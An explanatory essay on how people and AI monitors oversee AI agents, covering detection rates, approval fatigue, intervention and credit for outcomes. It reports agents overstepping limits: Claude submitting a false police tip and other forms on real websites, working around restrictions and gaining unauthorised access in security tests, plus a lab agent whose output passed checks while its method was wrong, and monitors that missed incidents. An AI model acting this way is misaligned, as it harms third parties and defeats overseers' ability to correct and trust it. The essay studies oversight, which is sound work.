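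Nadia could try to catch more departures by being more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before raising an alarm (the criterion). The standard version assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for acceptable actions and one for departures. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves:

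d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Nadia's d′ is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. If she lowers her criterion until she catches 95 percent of departures, her false-alarm rate rises to 25 percent at the same sensitivity. She would then investigate about 53 alarms a day instead of 13, which would take two more hours and catch, on average, less than one extra departure.

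Improving her sensitivity would be better, because it can raise the hit rate without adding false alarms. For instance, the screen could show the purchase date next to each refund, so she could see at once whether the customer had missed the return deadline.

Her alarms become less informative as the agent improves. If only one action in 200 were a departure, and her hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 7 percent of her alarms would be real, and she might reasonably start to doubt them. Data & Society makes the related point that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

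### What the overseer needs to see

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available in time, the overseer must be able to detect the cues in it, and she must interpret them correctly. Data & Society's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, published in July 2026, includes good examples of how each can fail. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

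In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent's output file was tidy and its figures were within the permitted tolerance. But when the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent all of them, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

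This was a departure from the means corridor, but the result stayed inside the outcome corridor. The output file contained no sign of the departure, so a supervisor who received only the file could not have noticed it, however much she knew about flies.

Making everything available to users causes a different problem, because mistakes are hard to detect in a long record. Data & Society cites a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a record of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

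Ryo's own checks were much quicker. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot takes seconds to read, but only someone who knows how flies walk can interpret it.

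The plot would miss some faults, as would the theatre manager's comparison with old refunds. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the lines can still alternate.

The team also debated how much of the method to specify in the agent's instructions. A sparse prompt made the agent's assumptions easier to see, but in one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with it. Detailed limits may prevent some departures but give the supervisor less chance to learn how the agent works on its own.

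These illustrative cases come from one laboratory and don't show how often people catch or miss such faults. The leg plot is good evidence of what a useful cue looks like, but weaker evidence that someone would spot the problem while the agent was still working, because the team examined finished runs.

### Approval fatigue and lapses of vigilance

Nadia's hit rate probably won't stay at 75 percent all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". One cause is approval fatigue, as when Ruth starts approving her agent's requests without reading them. Another is that operators who rarely have to act lose track of what the system is doing. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an "irony of automation", since a more capable system leaves its operators less prepared for the rare moments when they have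 to intervene.

The two problems call for different remedies. If Nadia had fewer requests to approve, she could give each one more thought, but she would spend longer watching passively. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring, and that employers can make matters worse with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with research on how people use shortcuts. For example, experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests are inadequate.

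The argument is plausible, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reports no new experiment. Some of the work it cites is users' own accounts of losing concentration, and one study measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this shows how far a supervisor's hit rate falls during a shift. Passi co-wrote both the position paper and Data & Society's study, so neither is independent support for the other.

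One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. They reply more convincingly to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because a tired supervisor may not read the explanations either, and a better interface can't make up for a shift that is too long.

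Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and leave out awkward details. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed.

#### Telling a better agent from a worse supervisor

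Suppose Nadia raised 13 alarms a day in March but only five a day in June. She may have learned to recognise harmless actions, or she may have stopped looking closely. We can't tell which from her list of alarms, because it doesn't record what she missed.

One direct way to estimate Nadia's hit rate, the share of errors she catches, is to plant errors in the agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The estimate is rough unless there are many planted errors. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. A handful of planted errors can identify a supervisor who is barely looking, but can't distinguish a good one from an average one. The errors should also appear at different times of day, since she may be much better at ten in the morning than at five in the afternoon.

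Employers could also track whether reviews take longer when the agent's work is more complicated. If complicated work doesn't take longer to review, the supervisor may be approving by habit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on it without supervising any better.

They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and having the supervisor record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Nadia could work out what a customer is owed before looking at the agent's figure. This would take too long for every refund, but she could do it for a few each day, which would also keep her familiar with the policy.

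### From noticing to repair

Noticing a departure is only the first stage of correcting it. Suppose Nadia notices 75 percent of departures, has time to act on 60 percent of those, and makes the right correction in 80 percent of the cases where she has time. The share of all departures that she successfully corrects is:

0.75 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.36

Nearly two thirds of the departures go uncorrected, even though each figure looks respectable. She corrects an average of 1.4 of the four each day. If the departures are independent, she corrects all four on only about one day in 60.

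She would gain most by improving the weakest stage. Raising her hit rate to 95 percent would increase the total from 36 to about 46 percent, but having time to act in 95 percent of cases would increase it to 57 percent. The stages also affect one another. If she became more suspicious and had 53 alarms a day to investigate, the real ones would wait longer, and she would probably be too late for more of them.

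Estimating these figures for a real supervisor requires knowing when the agent acted, when the supervisor noticed, when she intervened and what the outcome was. A record that shows only that she raised an alarm gives no information about the other two stages.

Gaube and colleagues describe two preconditions for intervention. The first is that the overseer is able to act, which requires authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation. If several people share the job, they also have to coordinate. The hiring system that Gaube and colleagues used as an example had two official overseers, and they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, since each overseer might leave a doubtful case to the other.

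The second precondition is that a suitable intervention is feasible at that moment. If the agent has promised a customer a table by Saturday and the only van is already full, Nadia may see the mistake immediately and have the authority to act, but nothing she can do will get the table there in time. Interventions can also be too slow or too expensive, or they can introduce new errors, such as cancelling a refund the customer was entitled to.

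#### Why a stop button isn't enough

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", citing among other things their ability to interrupt the agent at any point. Data & Society argues that being able to intervene is only one of four components of oversight. Users also need to know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, and control how it works, for example by restricting its access to data.

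A stop button lets Nadia intervene, as the brakes let Frankfurt's coasting driver, but unlike his view of the road, it doesn't show her when she needs to. If she notices nothing, the first factor in the calculation is zero, so the result is zero. Even if she presses the button at the right moment, it prevents only what the agent would have done next and doesn't recover a refund the agent has just paid. Stopping can also leave a job half done, as when the agent has cancelled a customer's Thursday delivery but hasn't yet booked the one on Friday.

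#### What irreversible actions change

If Nadia sees that the agent has booked the wrong delivery slot, she may have days to change it. But if the agent emails one customer's address to another, it is too late to keep the address private by the time she notices. She can still apologise and warn the person affected.

For actions like these, she has to check beforehand. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. An escalation trigger could put her in the loop for irreversible actions and leave her on the loop for everything else. If 30 of the agent's 200 daily actions were irreversible and she spent three minutes on each, the approvals would take an hour and a half a day, and she could tire of them.

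A delay would demand less of her attention. If the shop held every outgoing email for half an hour, she could withdraw any in which she noticed a departure during that time, but customers would have to wait longer for their replies.

Public descriptions of AI agents rarely cover this part of oversight in detail. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63 documents, 37 clearly showed how the system recorded the agent's actions. Only six made clear where the checkpoints were, four whether the person or system checking the result was independent of the agent, and two how to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose technically detailed documents, so a typical description may include even less. But they studied only what was public, and some of the systems may have controls that their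 builders haven't described.

Detailed records may become a substitute for accountability. A complete log makes it easier to find out what went wrong, but users may discover the damage only when it is too late to prevent it.

### When another AI does the monitoring

Since Nadia can't read 2,000 actions a day, she might use a second AI system to choose which ones she reviews. Suppose it flags 90 percent of departures and 10 percent of acceptable actions, and she reviews only the flagged actions, with her usual hit and false-alarm rates. For each agent, she would review about 23 actions a day instead of 200 and catch 2.7 departures instead of three. Nearly three quarters of her alarms would be for actual departures. Reviewing ten agents would take her about 2.8 hours a day.

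This assumes that she is as good at judging the actions the monitor selects as she was at judging all of them. She may be worse if the monitor makes her complacent. She also cannot catch a departure that the monitor misses.

#### Supervisors that may intervene once

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well AI supervisors intervene in the work of other AI agents. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, on jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the agent proceed or replaced the action with another. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

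To find out whether an intervention had helped, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before it. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rate is the supervisor's effect, so the supervisor gets no credit when the agent would have recovered anyway.

| AI supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms in successful runs |
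|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than 50 percentage points. Recognising that something was wrong was evidently much easier than finding the right correction at the right time. The near-perfect hit rates also somewhat overstate how well the supervisors spotted problems, because a run had 17 checkpoints on average and an objection at any of them counted as an intervention. Still, most of the supervisors raised few false alarms, so they weren't objecting to everything.

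Canale and Soulis also tested four of these models on the same failing runs after they had ended. Each model saw the whole run, was told that the run had failed, and could correct any one step. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live, and the 14.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). When it supervised live, it tended to intervene early, and 81 percent of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

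The other three models showed no clear gap between explaining a failure and preventing it. But such a gap can exist, which also matters when judging a human supervisor. If Nadia can explain on Friday why Tuesday's refund was wrong, that doesn't show she would have stopped it on Tuesday.

These results may not carry over to real shops, or to human supervisors, whom the study didn't include. The agents under supervision were deliberately small models, and 71 percent of the runs were heading for failure. With fewer failures, false alarms would matter more. If only two runs in 100 were going to fail, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's false-alarm rate would raise about 31 false alarms for two real ones. The false alarms would do little harm in the simulation, because the agents nearly always completed the task anyway, but a person who had to investigate each one would soon lose patience.

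#### Whose competence it is

If an AI monitor detects a departure that Nadia would have missed, the detection isn't her achievement in the way that spotting it herself would be. She may still have contributed, perhaps by specifying what counts as a departure, testing the monitor with planted errors and choosing how sensitive to make it. Similarly, a laboratory technician who calibrates an instrument is part of the reason its readings are accurate. But if the monitor came with the software and she has never looked at its settings, the competence belongs to the people who built it.

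Nadia's contribution during the run, like the treasurer's, is the difference between her results and those of someone who adds no judgement. In the example above, a person who rejected everything the monitor flagged would turn down about 20 acceptable actions a day for each agent, while Nadia would turn down only one.

Some monitors also intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts by a model to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. This can be fast enough to stop irreversible actions, whereas a person reading a log would be too late. The person alerted didn't stop the action, but can find out why the model attempted it and change the conditions of the next run.

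A monitor's report that nothing is wrong covers only what the monitor examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which Anthropic identified only in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

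Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The known incidents served as a test of the search, rather like planted errors. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 40 percent. A Claude reviewer might also miss some faults if it shares the blind spots of the Claude model it is checking.

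In this case, people exposed the gap by preparing the material for METR, and they decided to search more widely. An AI system did most of the reading. Supervision on this scale depends on both people and AI, and anyone who claims to have supervised the work should be able to say how they would have found out that the monitor had missed something.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

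The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it only after more than two months.

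Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this kind of behaviour. It covers several cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

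Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Fortune adds that the company was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic's supervision of the tip does poorly when judged by the stages of control. Anthropic noticed the departure far too late to prevent it, since a false statement to the police is complete once someone submits it. Telling the police was the right correction, and it let them find the record. But the tip caused so little trouble mainly because the website had treated it as spam, which Anthropic did not control, so the lack of harm is not evidence that the supervision worked. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them where it came from.

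Anthropic's response was stronger than its monitoring had been. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system so the problem doesn't recur. Cutting off live web access is systemic because it prevents further false tips from those evaluations even if nobody is watching. It probably also makes some of the tests less realistic.

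Faster monitoring might have shortened the delay, but preventing the tip would have required a check before the model submitted the form. An instruction alone might not have been enough, since in a separate case that Fortune describes, the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A more reliable setup would let the model fill in a form on a real website but block submission until a person approved it, or run the whole test on copies of the pages.

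## Grading credit for humans in, on and out of the loop

Ruth, the office manager whose AI agent has to buy 40 laptops, could set the same limits and then supervise the purchase in different ways. She could approve each order, watch the orders go through with the power to stop them, or let the agent order on its own. If the purchase turns out well, how much credit she deserves may depend on which of these she did and how well she did it. To compare the cases, we need an account of what it means to deserve more or less credit for a success.

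### How far ability explains a success

Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, offers a theory of credit that covers both athletes and thinkers. On this theory, a person deserves credit for an action only if the action is valuable in the relevant way, it is the person's own, and the person's abilities are an important part of the explanation of it. Greco compares two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In the first, Griffey sprints towards the wall, leaps and catches the ball as he dives. In the second, he trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. Griffey deserves credit only for the first catch, because his ability explains only that one.

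Credit comes in degrees because an ability can be more or less important to an explanation. According to Greco, importance depends partly on what is unusual. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings but not in a welding shop, where sparks fly all the time. Importance also depends on what we want to find out. Ruth's firm will be most interested in the agent's reliability when deciding whether to keep paying for it, but will look at her limits and checks when deciding whether to put her in charge of next year's purchase.

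This flexibility lets people flatter themselves. Bucky Dent, a batter not known for home runs, hit one that knocked the Boston Red Sox out of the play-offs. Boston fans call it luck, because the ball would have been a routine out in any other ballpark. Fans of his own team, the New York Yankees, say he was strong enough to hit it that far. A supervisor and the company that built her agent could disagree about a good result in the same way. Greco answers that importance depends on what is in fact normal, not just on what someone happens to notice. To apply this to Ruth, we would need to know how often the agent succeeds without her.

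Sosa (2026), in *La epistemología*, measures degrees of control more exactly, by how likely a person's attempt is to succeed given their abilities, condition and circumstances. Competence requires this probability to exceed some threshold, and an archer gets credit for a hit only if hers does.

The success also has to manifest the competence. In Sosa's example, an archer shoots straight at the target, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot shows skill, but the hit is due to the second gust. Similarly, suppose Ruth's brief rules out unknown shops, but the agent ignores it and tries to order from one. The shop's payment page crashes, so the agent turns to an approved seller. Her brief was good, but her competence doesn't explain why the result is within her limits.

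Pavese (2024) explains in *Knowledge, skills, and creditability* that having a skill isn't enough for credit either. A good skier might become overconfident, attempt a jump far more difficult than any she has tried, and land it by luck. She wouldn't have tried it without her skill, but she didn't land it by exercising that skill. Similarly, Ruth's reputation as a careful buyer might persuade the firm to let her use an agent. If she then forgets to check anything, her competence helped bring about the purchase, but she gets no credit for how well it went.

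When an AI agent does the work, Sosa's measure needs to be adjusted to separate out the human's contribution. If the agent counts as part of Ruth's circumstances, a reliable agent makes her likely to succeed even if she only passes on the request.

### Several contributors to one result

In *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) argue that it is misleading to ask who created an AI-generated image, because a collective did. The collective can include the user, the AI system and the artists whose work the system learned from. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark grade each contribution on several features, which the table applies to Ruth.

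| Feature | What it measures | Ruth's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How different the result would be without the contribution | High if the agent would have bought worse laptops without her limits and checks |
| Control | How precisely and reliably the contributor can steer the result | High if she could have got a different seller or model by wanting one |
| Originality | Whether the contribution is new and the contributor's own | Low, since buying laptops is routine |
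| Time and effort | How much of the work the contributor did | Low, unless she checks every order carefully |
| Leadership | Whether the contributor pursued a specific aim | High, because the aim was hers |
| Independence | Whether the contributor worked without detailed guidance | High, apart from the firm's list of sellers |
| Directness | How closely the contribution shaped this particular result | High if she approves orders, lower if she leaves |

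No single feature is necessary or sufficient for credit. The less direct a person's contribution is, the less the other features count. For example, a friend who lends a painter a studio makes her paintings possible but doesn't shape any of them.

Khosrowi and colleagues contrast two users of an image generator. Jake types "cat on a mat" and picks one of the four pictures it offers. Jill, an experienced artist, starts from her own sketch of a polluted ocean in the palm of a hand and keeps correcting the system until the picture matches what she has in mind. Jill deserves a large share of the credit for her picture, but Jake deserves less credit for his than the system does. Like the coasting driver, Jill would still have had control if the first picture had been right, provided she would have corrected a wrong one.

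*Growing the Image* (Young and Terrone 2024) argues against crediting an AI system by comparing it to wine splashing into a glass while someone takes photographs. Nobody controls exactly how the wine moves, but we don't credit the wine for the pictures. Khosrowi and colleagues argue that credit for Jake's cat has to go somewhere, and that it would be arbitrary to deny it to the system when a friend who drew the cat would get it. That argument isn't fully convincing, because some good results depend on things that deserve no credit. A farmer doesn't get extra credit for the sunshine that helped the harvest just because the sun deserves none. So even if Ruth's agent deserves no credit, she doesn't automatically get credit for its part in the success.

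The shares also don't have to add up to 100 percent. Baum and colleagues say that responsibility for harm isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so a supervisor and the company that provides her agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Contributions to a success can overlap too. If the laptops' low price depended on both Ruth's strict budget and the agent's thorough search, neither contribution makes the other smaller.

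### Three ways to supervise the purchase

Suppose the agent places four orders, one for each of the firm's offices, and buys all 40 laptops from an approved seller for £38,500 in total. Ruth's brief is the same in each version of the example, except that one of these arrangements replaces her rule about orders above £10,000.

| Arrangement | Parts of supervisory know-how she exercises | What she can claim |
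|---|---|---|
| **In the loop:** she reads each order and approves or refuses it | Setting limits, noticing departures, and intervening if an order is wrong | "I bought the laptops", including the seller and model she approved |
| **On the loop:** she watches the orders and can cancel each one within an hour | The same three, but she has to act in time | "I bought the laptops", though only with the details she noticed and accepted |
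| **Out of the loop:** she sets the limits, leaves, and reads the log later | Setting limits, and noticing departures only afterwards | "I had them bought" or "I set up a process that bought them" |

The claims don't form a simple ranking. "I had them bought" is the easiest to earn, since someone who only typed "get us some computers" could say it. "I set up a process that bought them" sounds more modest than "I bought them", but setting up the process well may take more skill, because it has to work without the person who set it up.

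The claims for the first arrangement also assume that Ruth's approval is a real decision. She can't claim to have chosen a seller that the request didn't show her. And if the agent has already placed an order that nobody can cancel, asking her about it is notification rather than control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

#### The careless approver

Martin, who manages another branch of the firm, has to approve every order his agent proposes. He clicks "approve" within two seconds each time. Suppose the agent makes an acceptable purchase in 80 of 100 jobs, both when left alone and with Martin in the loop.

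Suppose Ruth supervises the same agent on the loop and, like the customer-service supervisor in the previous section, rescues 36 percent of the runs that would otherwise fail. That is about seven of the 20 failures, so about 87 jobs succeed. She deserves more credit than Martin, even though her agent can buy laptops without her and his can't buy them without him.

Martin could object that without his click there would be no laptops. A good reply from Khosrowi and colleagues is that credit of this kind depends on who shaped the result, not on who made a result possible. Greco's theory also gives Martin no credit for the laptops' quality, because no ability of his explains it.

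People like Martin are probably common because of approval fatigue, which Gomes and McPeak acknowledge even though they write for Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Approving may then have become a habit in Pavese's sense. She holds that skills, unlike habits, are sensitive to a change of goal. Someone who has just moved house, for example, may drive to the old address out of habit. We could test Martin by telling him that the firm now needs desktop computers and seeing whether he still approves laptops.

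A careful approver would usually do better than someone on the loop. The 36 percent rescue rate allows for problems that the supervisor notices too late to correct. If every order has to wait for Ruth's approval, she has time to correct any problem she notices. With the same rates of noticing problems (75 percent) and choosing the right correction (80 percent), she would rescue 60 percent of failures, raising the total to 92 successful jobs. But if the extra reading tired her so much that she noticed only 45 percent of problems, she would again rescue only 36 percent of failures.

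*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions and how well people recover from problems. This makes more sense than checking that an approval button exists, because a supervisor's position doesn't show how competent she is.

### How a better agent changes the supervisor's credit

The difference Ruth makes also depends on how good the agent is. If it succeeds with probability p when left alone, and she rescues 36 percent of failures without spoiling any successes, the combined success rate is:

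p + 0.36 × (1 − p)

The table compares a mediocre agent with a good one.

| | Agent succeeds 50% of the time alone | Agent succeeds 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with Ruth | 68% | 93.6% |
| Share of failures she rescues | 36% | 36% |
| Percentage points she adds | 18 | 3.6 |
| Share of successes that are rescues | About 26% | About 4% |

Ruth is equally competent in both cases. With the better agent, the success rate is higher, but she adds only a fifth as much to it. Should her credit depend on the difference she makes or on the competence she exercises?

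#### The case for the difference made

Credit for a result is supposed to reflect what explains it. With the better agent, 90 of about 94 successes would have happened without Ruth, so explaining the 94 mainly by her supervision would be misleading. If agents became perfect, basing credit on competence alone would let an excellent supervisor take credit for work she couldn't have improved. It would also hide how much of the success was due to the people who built the agent.

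Someone can be good at spotting faults and still make no difference overall. If Ruth also spoiled 4 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, for instance by cancelling good orders, the losses would offset the 3.6 points she adds to the better agent's success rate. With the mediocre agent, she would still add 16 points overall.

#### The case for the competence exercised

A goalkeeper who saves 36 percent of shots doesn't become worse when her team's defence improves and she faces fewer shots. It seems unfair for a software update to reduce Ruth's credit by four fifths.

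Crediting the difference a supervisor makes could also reward bad choices. If Ruth picked the mediocre agent over the good one, she would add 18 points instead of 3.6, but the firm would get fewer good purchases.

In most runs with a good agent, the supervisor has nothing to correct. If supervisors earned credit only for correcting the agent, one who stayed alert and ready throughout such a run would deserve no more credit than one who slept through it. That conflicts with the idea that readiness to correct is a form of control.

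#### Two kinds of credit

*Two problems of easy credit* (2009) separates credit as praiseworthiness from credit as attributability, in response to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that people come by some knowledge too easily to deserve credit for it. Ruth deserves the same praise for her supervision whichever agent she uses, if she exercises the same competence. To decide how much of the result we can attribute to her, we should look at the difference her competence made.

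The difference has to come from her competence. Someone who cancelled orders at random might occasionally stop a bad one, but only by luck.

The objections are much weaker if we count choosing the agent as part of Ruth's contribution, provided she chose it for good reasons. Compared with using the mediocre agent unsupervised, choosing the good one and supervising it adds 43.6 points, so she gets no extra credit for picking the worse agent. If the firm's IT department chose the agent, it deserves most of the credit for that difference.

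As with the customer-service supervisor, we should compare her with someone who adds no judgement, such as Martin, and not with an equally good colleague who would have taken her place. If we used the colleague, a surgeon would deserve no credit for an operation whenever another good surgeon was on duty.

Finally, we should measure the difference over many similar runs, as in Shepherd's account of control. Ruth then gets some credit for an uneventful run, because her readiness made success more likely. With the good agent, she gets only a little credit. If the log shows that she cancelled a bad order and got a good one in its place, she deserves much more credit for that particular run.

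#### The achievement gap

The fall from 18 points to 3.6 is a small example of what the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call an "achievement gap". They argue that automation can leave people with fewer significant achievements at work, which makes their work less meaningful. In their account, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person contributed to it substantially and not by luck, and if it took more effort or time. It also matters whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken people's contribution and reduce the effort and time they put in.

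Danaher and Nyholm treat supervisors as a partial exception, because people who plan the work and direct machines still contribute a lot to the result. But they think even supervisors can miss out on credit. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also supervised its use, but they didn't work out its winning moves.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the argument is ambiguous between a weak and a strong version. The weak version is only that automation may create achievement gaps. That seems right, but a gap in one task doesn't mean people achieve less overall. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of laptop purchases might succeed at only half of the firm's office moves. If Ruth supervised the moves instead, and was as good at it, she would add 18 points again.

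Skill seems a better guide than effort to how much credit a supervisor deserves. If credit simply rewarded effort, Ruth would deserve more for buying the laptops slowly by hand. Similarly, a supervisor who finds a fault in a minute because she knows where to look shouldn't get less credit than one who takes all afternoon. Pavese notes that acquiring and exercising a skill usually takes effort, so crediting skill and crediting effort mostly give the same results.

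### Credit for limits set beforehand

Out of the loop, Ruth can't rescue a run in progress. She might seem to deserve credit only for delegating well, and not for the laptops. The framework of Khosrowi and colleagues gives this some support, because her contribution is less direct than it would be if she approved each order. They discount the contribution of an image generator's developers for a similar reason, because developers usually make pictures possible without making any particular one.

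However, an archer is also out of the loop once the arrow has left the bow. She can't change its path, but we still credit her with hitting the target, not just with a good release. In passages that Pavese quotes, Sosa goes further and credits her with the hit no matter how likely a gust was to spoil it, as long as none came.

The comparison is imperfect because an arrow doesn't make decisions. After Ruth leaves, the agent decides which shops to search, which models to compare and when to order. Her credit for the result should therefore depend on how much her limits determined it. She could estimate this by simulating purchases. Suppose the agent makes an acceptable purchase in 50 of 100 simulations when the brief is "get us 40 laptops", and in 85 when it has her full brief. Her limits then add 35 percentage points, almost twice what she added by watching the mediocre agent.

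So a person who sets good limits can earn credit for the result itself, but only for the parts those limits explain, such as the choice of an approved seller. Ruth never asked for a long battery life, so for that she gets at most some credit for delegating to an agent that chooses well.

Deciding what to delegate is part of a supervisor's skill. In the 3:16 AM interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa contrasts competitive archery, where the archer has little choice of shot, with hunting, where the quality of a shot also depends on whether it was a good one to take. A firm can sensibly leave buying laptops to an agent if the laptops can be returned. Leaving an agent to choose a ten-year office lease would be a poor decision, even if the agent happened to find a good one.

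Baum and colleagues argue that when the supervisor leaves, luck lies less in whether the agent happens to act well and more in whether the instructions happen to cover what comes up. Ruth's brief didn't mention keyboards. She gets the British ones she needs if the approved seller stocks no others, but a seller that stocked Spanish ones would have sent her those. An equally careful manager might get the wrong keyboards, and we shouldn't rate the two very differently as supervisors.

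Repeated purchases give Ruth more chances to earn credit. Young and Terrone compare people who make images with AI to gardeners, who have skilful but incomplete control over something that develops by itself. A gardener can't decide exactly how a rose will grow, but she can prune it, see how it responds, and prune it differently next time. If Ruth reads the log after each purchase and improves the limits she sets, she will deserve more credit for the fifth purchase than for the first, even if she is out of the loop both times.

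### How much control people keep in practice

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 249,834 conversations with Claude on Anthropic's website in April and May 2026. An AI system rated each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results. In 72 percent of the conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18.2 percent, the AI did the task with little or no human input.

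The balance varied a lot between tasks. The AI worked with little or no human input in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations, 42.9 percent of those about making spreadsheets, and 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance. But almost every kind of task included the full range, so the task alone didn't determine how much control people kept.

People were also more involved when more was at stake. The share who used the AI's output without changing it fell from 21 percent for trivial tasks to 13 percent for high-stakes ones, such as those with major legal or financial consequences. The average conversation grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns.

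The share who substantially reworked the output rose to 60 percent for tasks in the second-highest category, but fell to 52 percent in the highest, where more people asked the AI to explain or expand on what it had written. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift could weaken oversight where it matters most. But people may also have been checking whether they could rely on the answer. The data don't distinguish people who tested the explanation from those who simply believed it.

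In about half of the conversations, something slowed the user down, such as a vague request or an invented fact. In 78.7 percent of those, the user actively tried to fix the problem. Challenging the AI's reasoning was among the most successful responses, with a productive outcome in 81.5 percent of cases. Other users just told the AI to try again, or gave up and changed the subject.

These results suggest that many people do more than accept what an AI system gives them. But the results measure involvement rather than competence, since a person can lead a conversation badly. The study also excluded Anthropic's agent products. In an ordinary chat, the user is already close to being in the loop, because the AI's answer usually has no effect until she acts on it. An agent that places orders can have effects without waiting for her to act.

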